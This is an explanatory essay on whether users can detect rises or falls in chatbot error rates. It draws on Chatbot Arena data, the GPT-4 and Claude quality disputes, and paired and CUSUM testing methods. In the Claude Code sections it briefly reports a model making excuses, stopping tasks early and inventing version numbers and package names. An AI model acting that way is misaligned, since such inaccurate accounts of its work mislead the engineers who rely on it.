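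Voters' preferences between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over the year. Its share had fallen by several points during 2023, but on far fewer votes. So people still preferred the same models but were less and less willing to call either answer good enough.

Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues estimate that the share for unchanged pairs rose by 17.8 points over the same period. If that rise and the effect of better models simply add up, better models alone would have cut the site-wide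 share from 19.4% to about 3%. This rough calculation suggests that voters could have missed a very large improvement if they had relied on how often they were dissatisfied.

The obvious objection is that something other than the voters changed. People might have asked harder questions, the companies might have run the same models with different settings, or changes to the website might have encouraged the fourth button. Chen and colleagues tested each of these:

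| Votes included or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of frozen models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
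| The same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Answer length matters because a new system prompt or output limit would often change it. None of the tests eliminates the rise, although some reduce it by a third or more.

The rows about voters show that the same voters became harsher over time, so the rise didn't come only from a change in who was voting. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere or had at least heard what it could do. Voters were no harsher in the vote right after an encounter with a strong model, so the standard seems to rise with months of experience rather than from one answer to the next.

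The case is weakest on the prompts, because the records contain no prompt text, only labels for features such as language, code and complexity. These labels explain about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so adjusting for them can't rule out that people asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. The stable ranking doesn't rule it out either, because both models can do worse on harder questions while the better one stays ahead. Prompts that recur often on the site would come closest to a fair repeat of the same test. The estimate for those is 1.61 points a month, but it is based on so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

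The "same voter" is actually a network address, which a household or an office can share. The data end in August 2024, and the voters are people who chose to spend time comparing chatbots. Standards may have risen faster or slower since then, or among people who just use one chatbot for work.

A vote for "both are bad" isn't a count of hallucinations either, because a voter can reject an answer for being dull, too short or a refusal. The study's implications for judgments of errors also depend on why voters became harsher, and the votes are consistent with two explanations. Voters may have become better at finding flaws, or they may have seen the same flaws as before and tolerated them less.

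If the analyst reads more closely than she used to, she will catch a larger share of the errors, which can hide a real fall in the error rate. But if only her standards have risen, a strict count of false statements will still show the fall. She might tell a colleague that the model is "no better than last year" because its answers now strike her as shallow, even though her own list of errors has got shorter.

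Either kind of change will mislead a company that watches users' ratings for signs that a model has got worse. Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 seemed to decline significantly. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift from its results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A frozen model can therefore serve as a reference for judging others, and a single user can apply the same idea in her own tests.

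### When errors become rare

Standards can also shift because the thing people are looking for becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For one group, this share then fell in steps to 6%, and these students began to call dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. When the share stayed at half, students' judgments didn't change.

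The result persisted when the students knew that blue dots would become rarer, when the researchers asked them to be consistent, when the most consistent could earn $10, and when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly. When blue dots became more common instead, the students became less willing to call a dot blue. The same widening occurred with threatening faces and with unethical research proposals. The groups were small (21 students in the first experiment), but the result held in all seven experiments.

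A user who meets fewer fabrications might likewise start to count a loosely worded sentence or an over-rounded figure as an error. Suppose 10% of the old model's responses contain a clear error and another 10% are borderline. If she counts a fifth of the borderline ones as errors, her total is 12% of responses. The new model makes half as many clear errors but produces as many borderline responses as before. If her standard stays the same, her total drops to 7%. If she now counts three fifths of the borderline responses, it drops only to 11%, which hides most of the improvement.

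But this effect depends on borderline cases, such as a bluish-purple dot that could fairly be called blue or purple. A wrong date is wrong however rare wrong dates have become, so a user who counts only errors in facts she can look up should be affected less than one who counts anything that seems misleading.

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, works in the opposite direction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that rarity makes people less willing to call an ambiguous item a target in visual search, whereas it made them more willing with the dots. One user could plausibly show both effects. She may overlook a rare wrong number in a long answer because she has stopped looking for it, yet object to a phrase she would have accepted a year ago.

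The students widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rarer, but on Arena the answers that voters rejected did not become rarer. The share of "both are bad" votes was about the same at the end as at the start. The voters' standard may instead have followed the quality of the best answers they knew. Both studies show that the same item can get a different verdict later, but they don't establish a common cause.

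### Which biases hide a fall and which invent one

Some of these biases can produce a change out of nothing, while others need a real change to work on:

| Bias | If the error rate has really fallen | If it hasn't changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the old model as worse than it was | The fall looks larger | She sees a fall |
| Expecting the improvement that the company announced | The fall looks larger | She sees a fall |
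| A memorable error by the old model | The fall looks larger | She sees a fall |
| A memorable error by the new model | The fall looks smaller | She sees a rise |
| Closer scrutiny or a higher threshold | The fall looks smaller | She sees a rise |
| Overestimating small frequencies and underestimating large ones | The fall looks smaller | No effect |
| A wider idea of what counts as an error | The fall looks smaller | No effect |

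The two biases in the last rows explain why someone might say "about the same" after the error rate has fallen. They can't make her see an improvement that didn't happen, and on their own they can't make her see a decline. If she wrongly reports fewer errors, something else must be the cause, such as a belief in progress or an announcement.

The biases probably also act at different times. An announcement affects her most in the first days with a new model, before she has had time to check much. On Arena, standards rose over months. The same people could therefore praise a model in its first week and complain about it six months later, even if it never changed.

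## User reports that were later checked

Other complaints did concern real changes. In 2025 and again in 2026, users noticed faults in Anthropic's products before the company found them. These cases are stronger evidence of users' judgment if the faults were small and if users rarely made similar complaints when there was no fault.

### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, many enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. A popular theory, which OpenAI denied, was that the company had degraded it to save money. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a paper from Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to prove the users right. It compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on several kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy on questions like "Is 17077 prime?" had dropped from 98% to 2%, and this was the result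 that made the news, for instance in Fortune (2023).

All the numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A test made up only of primes gives full marks to a model that always guesses "prime" and zero to one that always guesses "composite", though neither can tell the two kinds of number apart.

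In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is about the 50% a model would get by always answering "composite". The March score looks like real skill, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the versions were equally awful.

The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and only about one in twenty random composites in that range is as hard. If the March version still got 98% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to score 84% overall. About two thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, so the March version may have done little more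 than classify numbers ending in 5 or an even digit as composite and all others as prime.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model's behaviour can change while its capability stays the same. Capability, meaning what the model can do with the right prompt, comes mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers regularly use fine-tuning to change behaviour, which is what the model does with a particular prompt. The June version had largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer on the prime test shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that knowing the capability is still there may not help a user whose prompts stop working.

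None of this settles whether users had sensed a real decline. OpenAI had certainly changed GPT-4, but Chen and colleagues didn't rerun the requests that people were complaining about, and few people use a chatbot to check whether numbers are prime. On questions that require combining several facts, the June version did better than the March one. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that repeatedly asked ChatGPT the same questions, some of them daily. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were below 5%. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that people were seeing more of the flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

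### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

The evidence for users' judgment is much stronger for August 2025. Some users reported early in the month that Claude's answers had got worse. By the end of the month, developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly changed them.

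On 17 September, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which attributed the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models. The dates below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
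| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) |
| Servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | No figure |
| A compiler error disturbed the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | No figure |

Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first reports from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing bug a month after the bug first appeared.

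At first, when it misrouted 0.8% of requests, that bug should have been invisible to an ordinary user. Suppose a misrouted request had a 50% chance of producing an error instead of the usual 10%. The overall error rate would then rise from 10% to 10.3%, and the analyst would need about 140,000 checked answers in each period to detect the difference.

But the bug didn't affect everyone equally. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, quoted the postmortem as saying that the routing was "sticky". Once one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. For a user stuck on such a server, the error rate in this example would rise from 10% to 50%, and the user could detect that by checking about twenty answers in each period. So a few people could have had good reason to complain while most customers noticed nothing.

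About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Google's Vertex AI service, fewer than 4 requests in a million went to the wrong servers, and a programmer who used Claude Code through Vertex wrote on Hacker News that they had never noticed any decline. This is only one person's report, written after the figures came out. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that online complaints had made the bugs seem more common than they were, and another replied with the 30% figure.

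The reports from early August are less convincing. A few users may have hit the routing bug, which affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at the time. Many of the others were probably complaining about ordinary errors while the bug happened to be active.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and a trial with a small group of users to catch such problems. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why these checks failed. Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations missed the problems users were describing. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic also found that the compiler error was inconsistent, with the same prompt working on one request and failing on the next, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were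 running.

The users correctly noticed a problem, but they were mistaken about its cause if Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load is true. Outsiders can't check that statement, but the bugs are enough to explain the symptoms.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic sometimes finds a fault much faster. An engineer on the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News that the company had introduced one on 26 January 2026 and withdrawn it two days later. The problems that began in March took longer. On 23 April, the company traced the complaints to three changes, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

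| Change | In effect | What users met |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| A system prompt that limited the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic again found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. LeadDev, a site for software managers, quotes a technology executive who pointed out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

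Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the company's tests showed only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside Claude Code, and most users kept the new setting. Users who said that Claude had become less intelligent were therefore noticing a real trade-off whose size the company had misjudged. They were also partly right to suspect that Anthropic had deliberately reduced the model's effort, although the company says its main reason was long waits, not a shortage of computing power.

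The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, Claude Code cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, many of whom used a different build from the public one. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, even after users' reports.

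Anthropic calls such old sessions a corner case, but how rare they are depends on the user. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. A company can easily overlook a fault that affects few of its users, even if it affects some of them nearly all day.

The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. User reports may have prompted the investigation, but Anthropic found this cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. If that means three percentage points, say from 70% of tasks completed to 67%, a user would need to run nearly 3,800 tasks with each prompt to detect it, and the new prompt was in use for four days.

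### What 6,852 session files showed

Most of the complaints that spring were anecdotes. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, had records. On 2 April, she reported on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, as vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* recounts. Her evidence was an analysis of 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. Her collaborator Ben Vanik had Claude produce it from his logs and published the full text under the name benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It includes these figures, in which a tool call is a single action such as reading a file or running a command:

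| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts don't depend on anyone's memory, so they are much better evidence than a remark like "it used to be smarter". They aren't error rates, though. A model might read fewer files because it can do the task with fewer, and the number of interruptions also depends on the user's patience.

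A script that Vanik wrote to catch Claude making excuses or stopping early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. However, the analysis also describes the script as unnecessary in the earlier, good period, so it may not have gone off then only because nobody was running it.

Anthropic's explanation supports Laurenzo's general complaint but fits the dates of her evidence poorly. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The bug that discarded reasoning began in the last week covered by the logs, and the length limit came two weeks after the logs ended. Of the three changes, only the lower default effort could explain the problems during most of March, but Vanik said he had been running Claude at maximum effort, and Laurenzo said no combination of effort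 settings had cured the problem.

On 6 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny and named an earlier change as a possible cause. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude began adjusting its own reasoning time for each step, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. This change fits the February decline much better, but Anthropic doesn't list it among the three causes.

Vanik's work had also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, he moved to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects, and his recorded requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The published percentages imply that the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 for 8 to 23 March. The baseline is small and comes from different work, so the change in tasks could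 account for some of the decline.

Two of the analysis's causal claims are less well supported. The main one was that quality fell as Anthropic began to hide the model's reasoning from the session files, between 5 and 12 March. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, and the later explanation gives no reason to doubt him. The other was that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. The analysis's own estimates for the weeks after 8 March show about 18% less reasoning outside working hours than during them, although many users believed that Claude was worst during American business hours. The analysis still infers rationing from the large differences between individual hours, but the highest figure, for 1 a.m., is based on 13 samples. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied its changes were related to a shortage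 of computing power.

The claim that held up best is that less reasoning leads to worse work. Anthropic says longer thinking generally improves output, and it reversed the lower default. Some evidence also links less reasoning to hallucinations. After another user sent in five transcripts, Cherny reported that Claude had invented a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages on turns where it had done no reasoning. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user had set effort to high throughout. Cherny suggested switching off adaptive thinking. One person said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon reported similar failures with it off. A dissatisfied customer chose the five transcripts, so they can't show how common the problem was.

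### Complaints without a known cause

Some complaints continued after the repairs. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) quotes a user who said, after all three fixes, that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days. No published test shows whether Anthropic had missed a fourth fault or this person had begun to blame ordinary mistakes on the company.

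Nolan also reports two measurements that are hard to reconcile. Veracode, which tests code security, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks, about the same as the older Opus 4.1 (51%) and Sonnet 4.5 (50%). Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode compared models on set tasks and looked only at security, while Kennedy's figure also covered other defects and unfinished tasks. Without his team's task mix and scoring method, it isn't clear what fell by 47%.

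The Hacker News discussion of the January fault concerned a public tracker that gave Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. A co-creator of SWE-bench, a well-known set of such tasks, warned that much of the change in the tracker's scores could be chance. If Claude completes half the tasks on average, sampling noise alone can move its daily score about 14 percentage points either way. The January fault was real, but a tracker of this size would often show a similar dip without a fault.

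User reports of improvement that were later checked are much harder to find. Developers usually announce a fall in errors at launch, so later praise isn't independent evidence of it. Users may not mention improvements that nobody advertises. While people were complaining about GPT-4 in 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 on Chen and colleagues' prime test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, but this played little part in the dispute.

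### Why the record flatters users

Companies write long explanations when they find a fault, but when they find nothing they may issue only a short denial, and the complaint eventually fades. If a product gets worse and nobody notices, there is usually no written account of it.

Suppose a company makes 100 updates, of which ten make its product worse. Users complain loudly after six of those ten and after 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so they are right in six cases out of 24, or a quarter of the time. But the company publishes only six explanations, each confirming that users were right, and journalists report them all. Someone who judged from the published explanations would think that users' complaints were always justified and would not know about the four faults that users missed.

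Nobody knows how many user reports are false alarms, but false alarms are probably common. On Chatbot Arena, votes made 17 of 18 frozen models appear to decline. Complaints are also so numerous that a company that discovers a bug will nearly always find that somebody had complained at about the right time. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots, from November 2022 to June 2025. The most common problems users reported were failures of validity and reliability, a category that includes false answers. Li and colleagues didn't check whether the complaints were accurate.

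The selection of checked reports can also make users look less accurate than they are. In 2023, OpenAI denied that it had degraded GPT-4 and published nothing like Anthropic's later accounts, so those complaints remain unresolved. A company's internal search can miss a real fault. According to vibecodehq, Cherny said when asked that he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline. Four days after his public reply, Anthropic fixed the bug that had been discarding Claude's reasoning since 26 March.

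### Why a fall in factual errors is harder to notice

The faults that users caught began on particular days, and at least some people met them over and over. A programmer whose session has been idle for an hour and who then watches Claude forget its own plan several times in a row doesn't need 432 checked answers. The symptoms were also easy to recognise and to show to others, such as odd characters in the middle of an answer. And with so many people using the products, even a fault that hit few of them produced a stream of similar reports. (How much such reports add to one another is a question for a later section.)

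A fall in the rate of factual errors from 8.8% to 5.8% of responses has few of these features. It may arrive on a single day with a new model, but if it is spread over several small updates, users have no single date around which to compare experiences. The improvement consists of errors that don't happen, so users have nothing to screenshot and post. Any one user is also unlikely to see the whole improvement in one afternoon. A sudden rise in errors would be easier to notice, particularly if the model kept making up the same kind of thing.

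Logs are less useful for counting factual errors than for counting actions. Claude Code's session files record every file that Claude reads or edits, so a program can count those actions in 6,852 sessions. A chat history doesn't mark which statements are false, so somebody has to check each one.

Checking a report also requires that users kept their records. Vanik said that Claude Code deletes session files after 20 days by default, so most people had only their memories of how it had worked in January. Claude had also deleted most of his own January files.

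## Tests a user can run instead of relying on impressions

The analyst can avoid the problem of deleted files by saving some of her prompts now, along with answers she has verified. When a new model arrives, she can give the same prompts to both versions, if the old one is still available, and compare the results. Statisticians call this a paired test.

### The same prompts for both models

A user can start with a random sample of her past prompts, which keeps easy and hard requests in roughly the proportions of her work. She finds the correct answer to each and saves it with the prompt. When the new model comes out, she sends every prompt to both versions in new conversations. A colleague or a short script then removes the models' names and shuffles the answers. She grades them all before looking up which model wrote which.

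| Step | Source of error it removes |
|---|---|
| Give both versions the same prompts | Task drift |
| Use the same search setting, reasoning effort and instructions | Changes in the product around the model |
| Grade every answer against a saved correct one | Errors she would miss when reading, and faulty memory of the old model |
| Grade both versions' answers together, in random order | A standard that rises between two periods |
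| Hide which model wrote each answer | Expectations raised by the launch announcement |

The old version does the job that frozen models did on Chatbot Arena, because any change in her standard affects both sets of answers.

Even with the names hidden, a user will soon recognise the new version if it writes shorter answers or uses more headings. Checking responses against the saved answers limits the resulting bias, because she can see whether a founding date matches regardless of which model gave it.

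Saving only the prompts that went wrong would bias the test toward the new model. Even the old model would get some of them right on a second try, as with the conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged. Getting fresh answers from both versions solves this problem, but the sample would still favour the new model because it would contain the old model's weak spots and few of the new one's.

### Counting only the disagreements

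Suppose she runs 218 prompts and gets these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 194 | 2 |
| **Old model wrong** | 13 | 9 |

The old model made errors on 22 prompts (10%) and the new one on 11 (5%). On 203 prompts, both were right or both were wrong, so those prompts don't help her decide which model is better. On the other 15, the new model was right 13 times and the old one twice. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 15 tosses would split 13 to 2 or more unevenly only 0.7% of the time (McNemar's test).

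If the change is large, a much smaller set is enough. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems. A new method solves eight that the old one got wrong and fails on one that the old one got right, and the two have the same result on the other 11. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur by chance 3.9% of the time.

With so few disagreements, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven developed overreactive airways and one recovered. The usual approximate formula gives a probability of 3.4% for a split at least this uneven, and the exact calculation gives 7.0%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called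 the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact figure and gives 3.9%. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. The exact test's rate was below 3% in most of them but, as a result, it misses more real changes.

### Where the saving comes from

In the example, only the old model fails on 6% of prompts and only the new one on 1%. The manual for the statistics program Stata, *power pairedproportions*, has a formula for the number of prompts she needs, which for a two-sided test is in practice

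n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − f²)]² / f²

where d is the share of prompts on which the models differ and f is the fall in the error rate. Here d is 0.07 and f is 0.05:

- 1.96 × √0.07 = 0.519
- 0.84 × √(0.07 − 0.0025) = 0.218
- (0.519 + 0.218) ÷ 0.05 = 14.74
- 14.74² = 217.3, which rounds up to 218

Without pairing, she needed 432 checked answers in each period, or 864 in all. Now she grades 436 answers, two for each of 218 prompts, and has to find the correct answer only once per prompt, because she saves it and uses it to grade both models.

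The saving depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts. In every row of this table, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%:

| Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Both fail | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 4% | 218 |
| 8% | 3% | 2% | 343 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 438 |

In the last row, the models' errors are unrelated, so pairing saves no prompts, although it still protects her against task drift. Successive versions from one company probably share many weaknesses, but she won't know how many until she has run the test once.

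### Amazon's test for damaged models

Companies can use the same method to check whether a change has made a model worse. They often store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time, which can reduce its accuracy. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) developed a way to detect such losses using an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only for a decline. It gives the probability that, if the two models were equally accurate, the altered one would do at least this badly on the questions that only one of them answered correctly.

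One experiment lowered the precision of the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. On 25,282 benchmark questions, 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. Accuracy dropped by only 0.79 percentage points, but if the change had done no harm, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than twice in 100,000 tries. Treating the accuracy scores before and after the change as independent would have more than doubled the uncertainty in the size of the drop.

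The smallest drop Kübler and colleagues detected was 0.3 points, on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, where 453 answers to 20,282 questions got worse and 395 got better. The evidence for this drop is much weaker. A one-sided test put the probability of such a split by chance at 2.5%, and a two-sided test would have put it at about 5%. They also flag a model if any one of three related tests falls below 5%, which raises the risk of a false alarm. So 0.3 points is about the smallest drop that 20,000 questions can show, and with 218 questions the analyst could detect only much larger ones.

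They also ran the unchanged 8B model twice with the same command. The scores changed for 1.3% of the answers, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better, because tiny rounding differences can lead a model to a different answer. A user who finds that a few of her prompts have started to fail may therefore still be using the same model. She also needs to count the prompts that have started to work.

Kübler and colleagues advise testers to drop questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ. They had the 8B model answer 12,032 questions ten times each, with some randomness added, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping these removed almost half the set but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the model and two altered versions of it.

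Dropping the prompts that the old model always solved or always failed works when the new model is a slightly altered copy of it. The analyst should be more careful with a new generation, which may well fail some of the prompts the old model always solved, or solve some it always failed. If she drops either group, she could miss the changes that matter most to her. The error rates on the remaining prompts also no longer describe her work.

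### A random audit

A paired test covers only the prompts she saved. To track errors in her current work, she can check a small random sample of each week's answers. If she gets 100 answers in a week, she can number them, have a computer pick ten at random, and verify every claim in those ten.

How a user chooses which answers to check matters more than how many she checks. Suppose ten of every 100 answers are wrong, and she checks the 20 that look most doubtful. She finds eight errors, or 40%. A few months later, now more cautious, she checks the 40 most doubtful and finds nine errors, or 22.5%. The error rate she records has fallen by almost half, though the model hasn't changed. A random sample of ten answers would contain one error on average in both periods.

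A random sample is still subject to noise. After 20 weeks, she has 200 checked answers, and a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of about four percentage points either way. More weeks will shrink that margin, but checking more doubtful answers would not make them representative of all answers. She also has to check every answer the computer picks, because skipping those that would take an hour to verify would remove the hardest requests from the sample.

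Before checking an answer, a user should note the date, the model, the settings and the type of request, so that she can still compare results for the same type when her mix of tasks changes. Two or three types are probably enough. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), who monitored births at a hospital, warn in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* that every extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

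At ten answers a week, she would need about 43 weeks with each model to reach 432. Five colleagues who each audit ten of their own answers a week would need about nine weeks with each model, provided they keep the same mix of people in both periods.

### A running chart

A user who checks her audit results every week is more likely to get a false alarm than one who checks once. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart accounts for these repeated checks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and factories used it to monitor production before hospitals adopted it.

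The chart weighs each result by how much more probable it is at one error rate than at another, as the ideal observer did in the section on memory. But the score never goes below zero, so she doesn't need to know when the change began. To watch for a fall from 10% to 5%, she adds 1 point for each correct answer and subtracts 13 for each error. (On a logarithmic scale, one error outweighs about 13 correct answers.) Suppose she sets the alarm at 60 points and gets these results:

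| Next results | Score |
|---|---|
| 8 correct | 8 |
| 1 error | 0, since it can't go below zero |
| 20 correct | 20 |
| 1 error | 7 |
| 30 correct | 37 |
| 1 error | 24 |
| 36 correct | 60, alarm |

The alarm comes after 97 checked answers, three of them wrong. The score is never allowed to fall below zero, because otherwise a run of errors months ago could leave it so low that she would wait a long time to see a later improvement. She can keep another chart to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, on which each error adds 6 points and each correct answer subtracts 1.

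A lower alarm level detects a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. For the chart in the example, the averages are:

| Alarm level | Checked answers until a false alarm | Checked answers until it detects a real halving |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 174 | 60 |
| 40 points | 376 | 89 |
| 60 points | 1,415 | 152 |

If she checks five answers a day and sets the alarm level at 60, she would get a false alarm about every nine months and detect a real halving of the error rate in about a month. These figures assume that the old error rate was 10%. If it was actually 8%, false alarms would come about every three months, so she needs a good estimate of the old rate before she starts.

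### What surgeons' charts show

Surgeons have used these charts for years to follow deaths and complications among their patients. In simulations, the charts detect repeated failures well but often miss small changes. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons whose patients had a 5% risk of death, using a chart set to look for a doubling of the odds and to give a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. They then tested several changes using charts with about the same rate of false alarms. When six patients in a row died, the chart was above its limit every time. When the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 32% of the charts were above the limit at the 200th patient. When the rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, 12% of the charts were above the limit 100 patients later, and only 15% were when the chart was designed to detect a rise that small.

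Sibanda and Sibanda tried the method on 4,028 births in 2005 at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. They counted babies with a low Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition, and kept separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers. The rate for the year was 0.67%, compared with 0.44% in earlier years, and the charts gave four alarms for a rise. But the charts were so sensitive that, according to the published false-alarm intervals, they would have given one or two such alarms in that many births even if nothing had changed.

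Higher limits would have made false alarms rarer but delayed the detection of real changes. For first-time mothers, raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 would have increased the average interval between false alarms of improvement from 1,030 births to 2,250. The delay before the chart detected a real halving of the odds would have grown from 550 births to 980.

A user also can't tell from an alarm what caused the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several parts of a language-model product that can change, including the prompts, model, search system, tools and refusal rules. Hospitals have a similar difficulty, because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will have more deaths. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, found that changes in the patient mix considerably affected the number of false alarms, even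 on charts that adjusted for each patient's risk.

Hospitals deal with part of this problem by estimating each patient's risk. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) did this for 45 surgeons and 10,974 operations in Lyon, and looked for both a doubling and a halving of serious complications. The analyst could likewise estimate an error rate for each type of request. Suppose the rates are 2% for routine requests and 30% for questions about obscure companies, and she wants to detect a halving of both. A correct answer about an obscure company should then count about 19 times as much towards a finding of improvement as a correct routine answer. This weighting keeps a week of easy questions from looking like an improvement in the model.

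### Old versions and old prompts

Once a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer run it. Before that happens, the analyst can run her saved prompts on the current model and keep the answers. When its successor is released, she can run the same prompts on it and shuffle the old and new answers together before grading them.

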